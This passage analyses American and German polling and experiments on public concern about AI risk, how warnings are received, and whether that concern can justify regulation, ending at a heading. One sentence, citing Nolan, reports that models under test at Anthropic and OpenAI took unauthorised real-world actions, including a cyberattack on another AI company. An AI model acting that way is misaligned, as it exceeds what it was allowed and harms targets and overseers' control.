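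Some evidence suggests that certain people tend to expect catastrophes of all kinds. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) discusses forecasts made by experts and by "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. Those who thought an AI catastrophe more likely also gave higher probabilities to nuclear and biological catastrophes. Part of this correlation is reasonable, because AI could help someone design a pathogen. But the pattern extended to catastrophes with no obvious connection to AI, which suggests that some forecasters are generally more pessimistic than others.

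The paper suggests that pessimists may be more likely to become experts on catastrophe, where they seldom get feedback that would correct their forecasts. Someone who predicts extinction by 2100 can't find out within months whether they were too gloomy, as an election forecaster can. However, the experts' forecasts are judgements of probability by an unusual group, so they are weak evidence about worry among the public.

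Among the public, general worry can help explain the age gap in concern about AI in YouGov's April 2023 poll, since young Americans were more concerned about extinction from any cause. But it can't easily explain why frequent users of AI were more concerned about AI than people who never use it, but no more concerned about nuclear weapons.

The evidence on temperament is also hard to reconcile with the dismissal. Stein and colleagues found a correlation of −0.07 between neuroticism and attitudes to AI, so neuroticism accounted for about 0.5% of the variance in those attitudes. In 2021, risk-averse Americans supported AI more than others did, at least after adjustment for techno-scepticism. Travis M.'s 12 traits, which did not include neuroticism, explained only 8% of the variance in concern.

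Temperament is even less able to explain changes over time. Between 2023 and 2026, Republicans' and Democrats' concern about AI moved in opposite directions without a matching change in their temperaments. Losing an election may have made Democrats more worried about many things, including AI, but that would be an effect of the election rather than of personality.

Some people who worry about AI are no doubt prone to worry in general, but most need not be. Even if neuroticism correlated with concern about AI at 0.2, about 44% of Americans one standard deviation below average in neuroticism would still be concerned, compared with 52% of all adults. That correlation would be nearly three times as large as the one Stein and colleagues found between neuroticism and attitudes toward AI.

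## What the findings imply for how warnings about AI are heard

Campaigners who want the public to take AI risk seriously could use the research on predictors to write different warnings for different audiences. They might tell conservatives about terrorists with AI-designed weapons, for example, and tell liberals about inequality. The argument for doing this runs as follows:

1. People who differ in ideology, party, age or temperament also differ in how concerned they are about AI.
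2. These traits change how people respond to a warning about AI.
3. So campaigners should match the warning to the audience.

### What tailoring requires

Studies of predictors support only premise 1. They measure how concerned people are, which says nothing about how much a warning would change their concern. A regression that includes both a trait and a message makes the difference clear:

concern = a + b × trait + c × message + d × (trait × message)

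Here "message" is 1 for people who received the warning and 0 for everyone else, and a trait score of 0 is average. Surveys estimate b, the link between the trait and concern. An experiment that assigns the warning at random can also estimate c, the warning's effect on someone with an average trait score. The same experiment can estimate d, the subject of Premise 2, which measures how much the warning's effect changes with the trait.

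Suppose 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans are concerned about AI, and a warning raises both figures by 5 points. Party still predicts concern, but campaigners would gain nothing by writing a separate warning for each party.

Even a large d may not justify tailoring. In this invented example, age changes how well two warnings work:

| Increase in concern | Warning about jobs | Warning about extinction |
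|---|---|---|
| Younger people | 8 points | 2 points |
| Older people | 4 points | 3 points |

The warning about jobs works better for both groups, so a campaign should use it for everyone. Tailoring the warning to each group would help only if the groups responded best to different warnings.

The experiments described so far show little sign of this. Castelo and Ward's moral reframing did not win over conservatives, and reading about racial bias in facial recognition lowered acceptance of the technology by a similar amount regardless of ideology. In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), the political scientist Alexander Coppock analysed survey experiments on many political topics and found that people from different groups usually changed their views in the same direction and by similar amounts. AI could be an exception, but campaigners would need evidence that it is.

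### Cultural cognition

Cultural cognition is the best-known reason to expect groups to hear the same warning differently. According to this theory, which Dan Kahan used to explain the white male effect, people accept or reject claims about risk partly to fit the values of their groups. Kahan places these values on two scales, one from hierarchy to equality and the other from individualism to community. Fitting in can be sensible for the individual, because one person's opinion about climate change has no effect on the climate, but they could lose friends over it if their group disagrees.

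In an experiment published in 2011, Kahan and his colleagues showed Americans a fictional scientist with excellent credentials. They randomly varied whether he described a risk, such as climate change, as high or low. People were more likely to consider him an expert when he took the position common in their own cultural group. If the same happens with AI, a famous computer scientist who warns about it will mostly convince people whose group already takes the risk seriously.

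An earlier experiment, on nanotechnology, is closer to the situation of AI because most participants knew little about the subject. Cultural groups had similar views when they received no information, but disagreed when they read a balanced account of the risks and benefits. Informing people about a new technology can therefore divide them along cultural lines.

The main objection is that these experiments can't distinguish protecting one's identity from ordinary reasoning by people who start with different beliefs. In 2019, James Druckman and Mary McGrath made this objection to research on climate change. Someone who already believes that climate scientists exaggerate can reasonably doubt one more scientist who agrees with the rest.

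Bayes' rule shows how this could work for AI. After hearing a warning, a person should multiply the odds of danger by this ratio:

probability of the warning if the danger is real ÷ probability of the warning if it isn't

Suppose Ann and Ben both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, and then hear a researcher at an AI company warn of one. Ann thinks a researcher would be 80% likely to give such a warning if the danger were real and 20% likely if it weren't. Ben thinks AI companies like to make their products sound powerful, so he puts the probabilities at 80% and 60%. Ann's estimate should rise to 31% and Ben's to only 13%, although neither is defending a group. If Ann's friends share her view of the companies and Ben's friends share his, a survey will find that the two groups hear the same warning differently.

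The two explanations lead to different advice. If Ben is protecting his identity, he needs to hear the warning from someone in his own group. If he distrusts the source, evidence that the researcher has nothing to gain might be enough, whatever group the researcher belongs to.

### Do warnings about extinction distract people from present harms?

Some critics say that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and fake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people from Prolific. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June, and balanced the samples for ideology and gender.

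Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about catastrophic dangers from AI. Others read headlines about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the writing consistent across topics.

Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows the effect of reading the catastrophic headlines, in points on each scale.

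| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm | 1–5 | 0.28 | – | 0.25 |
| AI can cause existential harm | 1–10 | – | – | 0.31 |
| AI can cause present harms | 1–5 | 0.18 | – | 0.12 |
| Present harms are likely | 1–10 | – | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| Present harms would have a large impact | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | 0.11 |

After adjustment for the number of hypotheses tested, only the effects of 0.28, 0.25 and 0.18 were clearly significant. The headlines made existential harm seem more plausible, and in Study 1 they did the same for present harms.

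The only sign of distraction was the fall of 0.42 in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance after the adjustment. It did not recur in Study 3, where the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.4. Brief exposure to headlines about catastrophe therefore probably doesn't make people take present harms much less seriously.

In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* quotes Gilardi saying people are "much more worried" about present risks. That goes a little beyond the data, because participants rated capability, likelihood and impact, not worry.

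The article reports average effects and doesn't compare liberals with conservatives, so it provides evidence about c in the regression above but not about d. It also leaves open whether warnings about the future distract institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that such warnings could still affect funding, expertise and what regulators pay attention to. For example, a regulator with ten inspectors has to choose which risks they work on, even if voters are worried about all of them.

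### Longer warnings

Longer warnings sometimes change people's views more. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, had 97 Americans read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other serious harms from AI. Afterwards, they viewed AI's impact on society less positively and had less confidence that testing could make AI safe. The evidence was overwhelming for the first change and strong for the second.

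Participants' expectations about AI replacing human workers apparently did not change after they read the warning, and the result for losing control of AI was inconclusive. The second result is surprising because warnings about catastrophe usually include loss of control. However, Hou and colleagues used different statements about control before and after the reading, which makes a change harder to detect. They also judged the warning's effect by comparing the same people before and after, so some of the change may have come from participants guessing what the researchers expected.

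The other 718 participants read neutral explanations of AI. Some versions described AI systems in human terms, for example as thinking and deciding, and others did not. The difference had little or no effect on most views. This suggests that campaigners should spend more time on a warning's content than on its style.

A live event also changed people's estimates of AI risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe, if advanced AI is developed unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70% after a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard University. People who were more familiar with the subject tended to change their estimates less (a correlation of −0.38).

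This is some support for premise 2, since familiarity was linked to how people responded. But people who knew the subject may have started with higher estimates, which left less room for an increase. The audience was also unusual in that half of them put the risk at 50% or more before the event, so their reactions are weak evidence of how someone who has never thought about the question would respond.

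### The message test of October 2025

A warning can change what people believe without making them act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested which warnings Americans thought would lead them to act. The researchers came from the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and openly favour mobilising the public to demand AI regulation.

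Researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In an online survey, 1,063 people answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages. For each question, they picked the message most likely to make them take action, such as signing a petition or contacting their representative, and the one least likely to. Each person saw each message about three times. A message scored well if people often picked it as the most likely to make them act and rarely as the least likely.

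Jobs scored highest, followed by children, and existential risk scored lowest overall. The paper's abstract states that existential risk came last in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it came last or second-last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The test measured what people said would persuade them. Nobody had to sign anything, and there was no message-free control group. The scores are also relative, so one theme had to come last even if all six would have worked. If a jobs message would persuade 25% of people to sign a petition and an extinction message 22%, the extinction message could still come last.

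Each theme had only three messages, so a single bad one can also lower a theme's average considerably. The mental health theme averaged below zero, but its average rose to zero when a message about an AI therapist was excluded.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies affect how people respond to AI warnings. Participants in their focus groups cared a great deal about work, but they tended to see retraining as their own responsibility and rarely connected the risk to jobs with political action. Someone who chooses the jobs message in a survey may therefore respond by retraining rather than by contacting their representative.

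Messages about inequality did best among people aged 25 to 34, and messages about mental health did best among people aged 35 to 44. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. With so many small groups, some of these differences may be due to chance. Messages about jobs and children did well among most groups, which is a reason to give most people the same warning.

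### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, report that two senior colleagues backed him publicly. One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Two days later, Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) showed 24.1 million views for one of Coxon's posts and said the story was dominating cable news.

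The Quinnipiac University Poll happened to ask the same question before and after these warnings. The share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives was 55% in March and 53% in the poll released on 30 September. The share who expected more good than harm was 34% both times.

These figures can't show that the warnings failed. The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points, and if September's was similar, the true change could range from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of about 3. The question was also about daily life, so it could miss a rise in fear of extinction. Quinnipiac asked about human survival in September, but the March release has no comparable question.

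Comparing March with September does not isolate the effect of one warning, and March was not a clean baseline. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) describes a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies called for tools to slow automated AI development. It also reports that models under test at Anthropic and OpenAI had taken unauthorised actions in the real world, including a cyberattack on another AI company. Any of these events could have raised concern, and useful new products could have lowered it.

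The warnings may also have reached too few people to change a national percentage. Even if every one of the 24.1 million views had come from a different American adult, about 9% of adults would have seen Coxon's post. If the post had led 10% of those readers to start expecting more harm than good from AI, the national share would have risen by less than one point. Television reached more people, but most viewers would have heard only a short summary.

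The share of people expecting AI to do more harm than good rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, before Coxon resigned, so something other than the resignation caused that rise.

### Who gives the warning

Employees of AI companies know things that outsiders don't, but they also have an interest in how people see their companies' products. VandeHei and Allen report that critics accuse the companies of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations and attract regulation that would protect them from competitors. Nolan reports that Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion.

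Coxon denied that the fears were a marketing stunt, and a researcher who resigns is a more credible witness than an executive who stays. Similar estimates existed before this publicity. Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5%, or 10% when asked specifically about humanity losing control of AI. Many people could still react like Ben, because they can't easily check a researcher's motives.

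In September, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. This distrust could make a warning less or more persuasive. Someone who thinks executives lie for profit may dismiss their warnings as advertising, or may believe an employee who contradicts their reassurances. Quinnipiac asked only about leaders, so its figure doesn't measure trust in the companies' researchers.

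People may also look for messengers who resemble them. In most studies women are more worried about AI than men, even though many of the best-known people warning of catastrophe are men. Resemblance may still help, but other influences on women's views evidently outweigh it.

An experiment could measure the effect of the messenger by attributing the same warning to different speakers, such as a company researcher, a university scientist, a retired general and a union leader. Researchers would have to record participants' party and values beforehand and test whether the most effective speaker differs between groups. Comparing reactions to real speakers wouldn't work as well, because they usually say different things.

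### When a warning becomes a party badge

Climate change is the standard example of a warning that divided the parties. In the late 1990s, Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to tell Gallup that the effects of global warming had begun. By 2008, the share who said so was more than 30 points higher among Democrats. During those years, the best-known American advocate of action was Al Gore, a former Democratic vice-president.

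The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula analysed news coverage of climate change and found more messages from Democratic leaders than from Republican ones. They argue that Republican voters became more sceptical partly in reaction to those messages. If they are right, hearing a warning from the other party's leaders can turn people against it even when their own leaders have said little. But the evidence comes from the timing of news and polls, and industry groups opposed to regulation were also trying to make voters doubt the science.

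Concern about AI has also become somewhat partisan. In March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were very concerned about AI. The shares who were at least somewhat concerned were 89% and 78%, so the parties differed more in how strongly they felt than in whether they were concerned.

In YouGov's polls, fear of extinction rose among liberals but not among conservatives. This sharper split would fit cultural cognition, but it would also fit the simpler explanation that conservatives trusted the president's judgement on AI.

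Unlike with climate change, the most prominent warnings about AI have come from scientists and company staff, not from one party's politicians. This could change if Democrats make AI a theme of their next presidential campaign. Suppose a candidate's warning raised concern by 6 points among Democrats and lowered it by 4 among Republicans. If the parties were equal in size, average concern would rise by 1 point, and the gap between the parties would grow by 10.

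Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that people in both parties were concerned about AI's effect on jobs, so warnings about jobs may be harder for one party to claim as its own. A campaign that blames job losses on one party's donors could still turn this shared worry into a partisan one. Warnings tailored to one party carry the same risk, because a message written for Democrats can reach Republicans within minutes on social media.

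Conservative messengers offer one way to limit this. In 2021, Matthew Goldberg and colleagues reported on an online advertising campaign in which conservatives and other speakers whom Republicans might trust talked about climate change. The campaign raised Republicans' acceptance that climate change is happening and harmful by several percentage points. The advertisements combined sympathetic speakers with arguments chosen for the audience, so it isn't clear which of the two caused the change. Researchers could test the speaker's effect in a campaign about AI by having a conservative and a liberal read the same script to randomly chosen Republicans.

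## Whether public concern can justify AI policy

A senator who wants to restrict AI may point out that most of her constituents are worried about it. She could be treating their worry as evidence that AI is dangerous, much as complaints from many tenants are evidence that a building is damp. Or she could be treating it as a democratic reason to act, on the grounds that her constituents will have to live with AI and should have a say in how companies develop it, whatever experts think of the danger.

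Public worry is weak evidence about a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Suppose the chance that most people are worried is 90% if advanced AI is very dangerous and 70% if it isn't, because films and frightening news would worry them anyway. By Bayes' rule, someone who put the chance of great danger at 10% should raise it to only 12.5% on learning that most people are worried. Even that increase may be too large. Many people worry because they have heard researchers' warnings, so anyone who has already taken those warnings into account would be counting them twice.

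People report more reliably on harms they have experienced themselves. For example, a pensioner who lost money to a caller with a cloned voice knows that the scam works. But officials can count such cases directly, without measuring public concern.

The democratic reason doesn't require the public to be a good judge of danger. It can be set out like this:

1. Most people are concerned about AI.
2. Their concern is stable and informed.
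3. Governments should answer public concern that is widespread, stable and informed.
4. So governments should limit the risks of AI.

The premises do not fully support the conclusion, because a government with good grounds for thinking AI is safe could also respond to people's concern by explaining those grounds. The argument is stronger if people also want limits on AI.

### What Americans wanted in 2026

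Three polling organisations asked Americans about limits on AI in 2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March, and ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* reports the results. The Quinnipiac University Poll and the AP-NORC Center, which the Associated Press runs with a research organisation at the University of Chicago, both asked in September. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, summarises the AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from a probability panel.

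| Opinion | Source | Share of adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development | Quinnipiac University Poll | 86% |
| Keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important government priority | Fortune, on the AP-NORC poll | about 80% |
| Companies should slow down, or stop until someone can evaluate the safety of powerful systems | Quinnipiac University Poll | 77% |
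| Government has done too little to regulate AI | ScienceBlog, on the Annenberg survey | about 67% |
| AI is developing too fast | Labow | 64% |

Some people who want limits on AI are not afraid of it. In Quinnipiac's survey, 86% of respondents supported safety standards and 73% were concerned about human survival, so at least 13% wanted standards without being concerned about survival. In the Annenberg survey, 43% of those who expected AI to have a very positive impact on the country still thought the government had done too little.

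Quinnipiac's question about standards mentions slower development, but people who think AI is developing too fast would regard a slowdown as a benefit. Their answers therefore don't show whether they would support standards that had a drawback. Competition with China is a harder test of support. In Politico's September poll, respondents split over whether slowing down was worth the risk of falling behind other countries.

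Respondents to the AP-NORC poll didn't have to choose between priorities, because they could rate all of them as important. About eight in ten rated human control highly, and a similar share rated protecting workers highly. Fortune reports that most also gave high ratings to economic growth, and about half did so for technological innovation. These ratings don't show how much growth people would give up to keep AI under control, so they are of little help to a government that has to make that trade-off.

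More people support slowing AI down than stopping it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports this from its own September poll. Quinnipiac also found that 47% of adults wanted companies to slow down, while 30% wanted them to stop until the safety of powerful systems could be evaluated.

ScienceBlog's own figures show that 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little, which contradicts its claim that Democrats, independents and Republicans want more regulation "in roughly equal measure". The AP-NORC poll found a similar gap, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans saying that AI was developing too fast. Party clearly matters, but it can't account for the majority, because 54% would still have said "too fast" if every American had answered as Republicans did.

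### Opinions made up on the spot

Premise 2 is harder to defend. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse argued that many people have no real opinion on political issues but give interviewers an answer anyway. According to the biographical article *Philip Converse*, people's answers on some issues were so inconsistent over two and four years that they seemed almost random. Converse later called these answers "non-attitudes". In a test from the 1970s, about a third of respondents in the Cincinnati area gave an opinion on the "Public Affairs Act of 1975", which researchers had invented.

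Something similar may have happened when interviewers asked people in Germany about AI regulation. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analysed telephone interviews conducted in June 2023 with a probability sample of 1,506 people. They estimate that only 23% had heard of the European Union's planned AI regulation, yet 92% gave an opinion on whether it was appropriate, too strict or not strict enough. At least 69% were therefore judging a regulation they hadn't heard of before. The interviewers may have described it first, which would make these opinions better informed than they seem, but these people still can't have thought about it for long.

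National percentages can stay the same even when individuals change their answers. In the Annenberg survey of February and March, 42% of Americans expected AI to have a negative impact on the country and 17% a positive one. These figures had barely changed by June and July, even though individuals' answers in the two periods correlated at only 0.64.

Converse considered an extreme explanation for such instability, that some people have fixed opinions and everyone else answers at random. If the random answers are spread in the same way as the fixed ones, the correlation equals the share of people with fixed opinions. Annenberg's correlation would then mean that 64% had a fixed opinion and the rest had none. But people may also have changed their minds for good reasons, or had a real opinion that one question measured badly.

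A third interview would help separate these explanations. If people were steadily changing their minds, the correlation between the first and third answers should fall to about 0.64 × 0.64 = 0.41, but if some people were answering at random, it should stay at 0.64. Converse found that correlations over four years were typically as high as those over two, so he suspected that much of the change he saw was not real.

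There is also evidence that people's views on AI are more coherent than random answers would be. In *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, 37.5% of respondents saw AI as replacing workers, with few benefits for anyone but firms, and they tended to favour taxing and regulating it. Another 33.5% thought AI would complement workers' skills, and they preferred policies to help workers adapt. Only 17% were highly uncertain about AI's economic effects.

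Another political scientist, John Zaller, argued in 1992 that people answer survey questions by drawing on whatever considerations come to mind, many of them picked up from political elites. He later wrote that he had exaggerated the importance of opinions formed this way and underestimated opinions that elites can't easily shape and that people may struggle to express in surveys.

Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, may hold an opinion of this kind. He told the Associated Press that his main concern about AI was job losses, including his own, and that he could picture self-driving trucks running up and down the motorway all day and night (Fortune). He wants to avoid those job losses, but he may have no view on how the government should license AI developers.

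Premise 2 is therefore more plausible for goals than for particular laws. Many people probably do want to protect workers and keep AI under human control, but their opinions about a named regulation may be non-attitudes. The argument may then give a government a reason to maintain that control, but not a reason to choose licensing over liability rules.

Voters can reasonably ask for protection against a danger that nobody has measured well, because they can't be expected to know what experts don't. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* finds that current models differ widely in their forecasts of which occupations AI threatens, and suggests that this may be why public opinion on AI's effects is unsettled.

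### How much people care

Politicians usually pay more attention to the issues voters care about most, which political scientists call salient. In November 2026, about four in ten midterm voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). That leaves about three in ten for all other issues combined, including AI. However, voters could give only one answer, so AI would have scored zero even if every voter had ranked it second.

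Exit polls show that AI affected how people voted, mainly through the data centres it needs. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue. Large majorities, including most Republicans, opposed having one in their community. People can oppose a data centre because of noise or electricity prices without worrying about AI itself, so these results are only weak evidence of how much voters care about AI risk.

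Voters who did care about AI had little reason to prefer either party on the issue. Labow reports that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither party to do a good job. A worried voter who trusts neither party can't send a clear message by switching from one to the other. This may partly explain AI's low salience in elections.

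There can be a democratic reason for a policy even when the issue has low salience. Few people would name food safety as the country's most important issue, but many would object if the government stopped inspecting food. Low salience matters more when a policy is expensive. For example, someone who mildly prefers slower AI development may accept independent safety tests but not a fall in their income.

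### The debunking argument

Some people would reject public concern about AI because of where it comes from. Their argument is:

1. People's worry about AI comes from temperament or party loyalty.
2. Neither has anything to do with whether AI is dangerous.
3. So their worry should carry no weight in policy.

Philosophers call this a debunking argument, because it tries to discredit a belief by explaining its causes.

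#### How much do temperament and party explain?

Premise 1 is too strong. Neuroticism accounted for only about 0.5% of the variance in Stein and colleagues' study, as did party in Pew's June 2026 survey. Even the widest partisan gap, in YouGov's September poll, corresponds to less than 6% of the variance.

However, these figures don't show that the rest of people's worry is reasonable. Variance explained measures differences between people, so it misses any cause that affects everyone equally. If every American had seen the same frightening film, the film could cause all of their worry and still explain none of the variance. Theusch himself mentioned *The Terminator*. A careful debunker would therefore point to films and news coverage instead of temperament, but would need evidence that this material misleads people about AI.

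#### Calm has causes too

If having psychological causes discredits concern about AI, it also discredits a lack of concern. For example, Republicans became less concerned as a Republican president promoted AI, and that change had no more to do with the safety of AI than the rise in concern among Democrats did.

In the German survey, among people who strongly agreed that AI would make everyday life easier, 23% strongly agreed that they feared it would become uncontrollable. Among those who strongly disagreed that it would make life easier, the share was 64%. An AI system's usefulness is poor evidence that people can control it, since a system could be very useful every day and still be hard to stop. How much people like a technology in general probably affects both answers.

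Anyone who dismisses concern about AI because psychological and political traits predict it would, to be consistent, have to dismiss lack of concern too. Policy would then have to rest on other evidence about AI, and the argument wouldn't favour doing nothing.

#### Origins and truth

A belief can be true even if someone holds it for bad reasons. For example, a man who checks for a gas leak every night because he is anxious may one night find one. So even a complete psychological explanation of why people worry about AI would not show that AI is safe.

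This reply is less effective against a more modest version of the argument. If the anxious man checks the gas every night whether or not he smells it, his getting out of bed gives his wife no evidence of a leak. Similarly, if temperament made people equally worried whether or not AI was dangerous, their worry would be no evidence of danger. The debunking argument can therefore weaken the evidence from public concern, though that evidence was already weak.

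#### Votes and motives

The democratic reason is less vulnerable to this objection. Democracies give people a say because they are subject to the laws, so people don't have to show that their political preferences have respectable causes. A timid voter's ballot counts as much as anyone else's, and nobody checks whether people who support lower taxes are motivated by greed.

Public concern cannot justify every policy. Fear of an ethnic minority would not justify taking away that minority's rights, however many people shared the fear. Most proposals for regulating AI companies don't raise this problem, but some responses to public fear could, such as banning a political group from using chatbots.

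Without regulation, AI companies decide how quickly to develop AI and how much testing is enough, although most Americans distrust those companies' leaders. An official who dismisses the public's preferences because of what caused them would need to explain why the companies' preferences, which also have causes, should count for more.

### Support for regulation without fear

The debunking argument also assumes that people want AI policy because they are worried. Cremaschi and colleagues tested how these and other views were connected, using a Bayesian network. This is a diagram in which arrows link variables, and the probability of each answer depends only on the variables whose arrows lead to it:

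P(all the answers) = Πᵢ P(answer i | the answers with arrows leading to i)

A computer searched for the set of arrows that best balanced accuracy against simplicity. The researchers ruled out some arrows in advance, including any from views of AI to demographics or voting intention, so an arrow's direction partly reflects their assumptions and doesn't show what causes what.

In the German survey, 90% of respondents wanted legal requirements for AI. About 70% at least somewhat feared that AI would become uncontrollable, so at least 20% wanted rules without sharing that fear. The researchers also calculated how much of the variance in each answer other variables explained.

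| Variable | Reported share of variance in support for legal rules | Reported share of variance in fear of uncontrollable AI |
|---|---|---|
| View of the planned EU regulation | 32.9% | 28.6% |
| Voting intention | 13.4% | 0.0% |
| Having recently met AI in the media | 12.3% | 0.1% |
| Fear of uncontrollable AI | 0.4% | – |
| Age | 0.5% | 2.3% |
| Belief that AI will make life easier | 0.0% | 41.0% |

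The larger percentages can't be right under the study's formula, which divides the variance in average support between groups by the total variance. Support was 93% among people who thought the EU regulation was not strict enough, 92% among those who thought it appropriate, 88% among those who didn't know, and 73% among those who thought it too strict, who made up only 11% of respondents. With these figures, differences between the groups account for about 4.5% of the variance, not 32.9%. For voting intention, the share can't be more than about 3%.

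The order of the three strongest predictors stays the same. Support for legal rules was 94% among left-wing voters, 88% among right-wing voters and 84% among everyone else. Because support was high in all three groups, there isn't much variance for any trait to explain.

The most important result for the debunking argument is that fear and support for rules were only weakly connected. Showing that Germans' fear of uncontrollable AI was irrational would therefore do little to discredit their support for regulation.

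The survey took place in 2023, and Germany's parties differ from America's. Still, Rethink Priorities' American poll from the same year also found no robust link between worry and support for a regulator.

### Should regulators correct public fears or respect them?

Legal scholars had a version of this debate about other risks two decades ago. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Cass Sunstein argued that people often misjudge risks because they rely on mental shortcuts, such as judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. This shortcut leads people to overestimate the danger of tornadoes and underestimate that of diabetes. Sunstein wanted to give more power to experts whom politicians couldn't easily pressure. They would use cost-benefit analysis, which compares the harm a rule is expected to prevent with the rule's cost.

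Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005), in *Fear of Democracy*, a review of the book for the *Harvard Law Review*, objected that Sunstein had ignored cultural cognition. They contrasted three models of how people judge risks:

- On the rational weigher model, people compare costs and benefits sensibly.
- On Sunstein's model, which Kahan and his co-authors called the irrational weigher, people try to do this but make mistakes.
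- On their own cultural evaluator model, people judge a risky activity by whether it belongs in the kind of society they want.

Kahan and colleagues argue that if the cultural evaluator model is right, experts who overrule public fears not only correct errors but also detach the law from ordinary people's views of a good society. For example, someone may oppose AI hiring tools partly because she thinks a person should decide who gets a job. An analysis that counted only wrongful rejections would leave out this objection, even if she had expressed it as a fear of errors.

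In *Misfearing*, Sunstein (2006) replied that cultural cognition is itself a product of limited human reasoning. For instance, people often believe what their friends believe because they have no time to check. According to the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2016), he held that officials in a democracy may ignore people's factual errors but should not neglect their values.

Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, answered that a real commitment to democracy rules out simply dismissing popular views of risk in this way. But they admitted they were unsure when such views deserve respect, and said they had overstated their position if they seemed to want officials to respect every culturally grounded belief, however mistaken.

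Kahan spent the next ten years testing Sunstein's reply. If cultural disagreement came from careless thinking, the people most inclined to careful reasoning should have disagreed least, but in several studies they disagreed most, on subjects such as climate change and gun control. In one experiment, people who were good with numbers were much better at reading a table about gun control when the correct answer suited their politics. Later attempts to replicate this finding have had mixed results. If the finding holds, it also weakens Kahan's side of the argument, because a fear that people defend with careful but biased reasoning can still be wrong.

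#### Applying the debate to AI

Sunstein's position is easiest to apply when experts agree on the facts. On AI catastrophe they don't, and cost-benefit analysis can give opposite answers depending on which expert the regulator believes. Suppose a pause in AI development costs 1 unit and would remove a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe, which would cost 200. If p is the probability of catastrophe without a pause, the benefit is:

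p × 0.1 × 200 = 20p

The regulator should reject the pause if the probability is 1%, when it is worth 0.2 units, and accept it at 10%, when it is worth 2. At 5%, the typical researcher's answer in the 2022 survey that Nolan cites, the costs and benefits are equal. These costs are invented, but the example shows that the result may depend on a disagreement experts can't settle. Someone then has to judge how much caution is appropriate. That is partly a question of values, and Sunstein himself thought officials should listen to the public on such questions.

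Sunstein's term "misfearing" covers neglecting serious dangers as well as fearing small ones, so his account doesn't favour calm over worry. AI could easily be a danger that people neglect, because nobody can remember an example of human extinction.

Kahan's account fits some AI issues better than others. Kahan meant it to explain why groups of citizens disagree about risks, but 91% of Americans told Quinnipiac that guardrails for AI were important. Cultural values may have more influence on what people want those guardrails to protect. In the AP-NORC poll, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to give high priority to competing with countries such as China, while Democrats were more likely to give high priority to limiting environmental harm.

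Kahan also suggested a possible defence of Sunstein's proposal in *Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein* (2005): technical arguments about costs and benefits can help opposing groups avoid a fight over values. For example, Republicans and Democrats might accept a safety standard based on test results, but reject the same standard if the other party presented it as a moral victory. However, officials may hide a choice about values inside a calculation that few voters can follow.

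### Fear of job losses and trust in democracy

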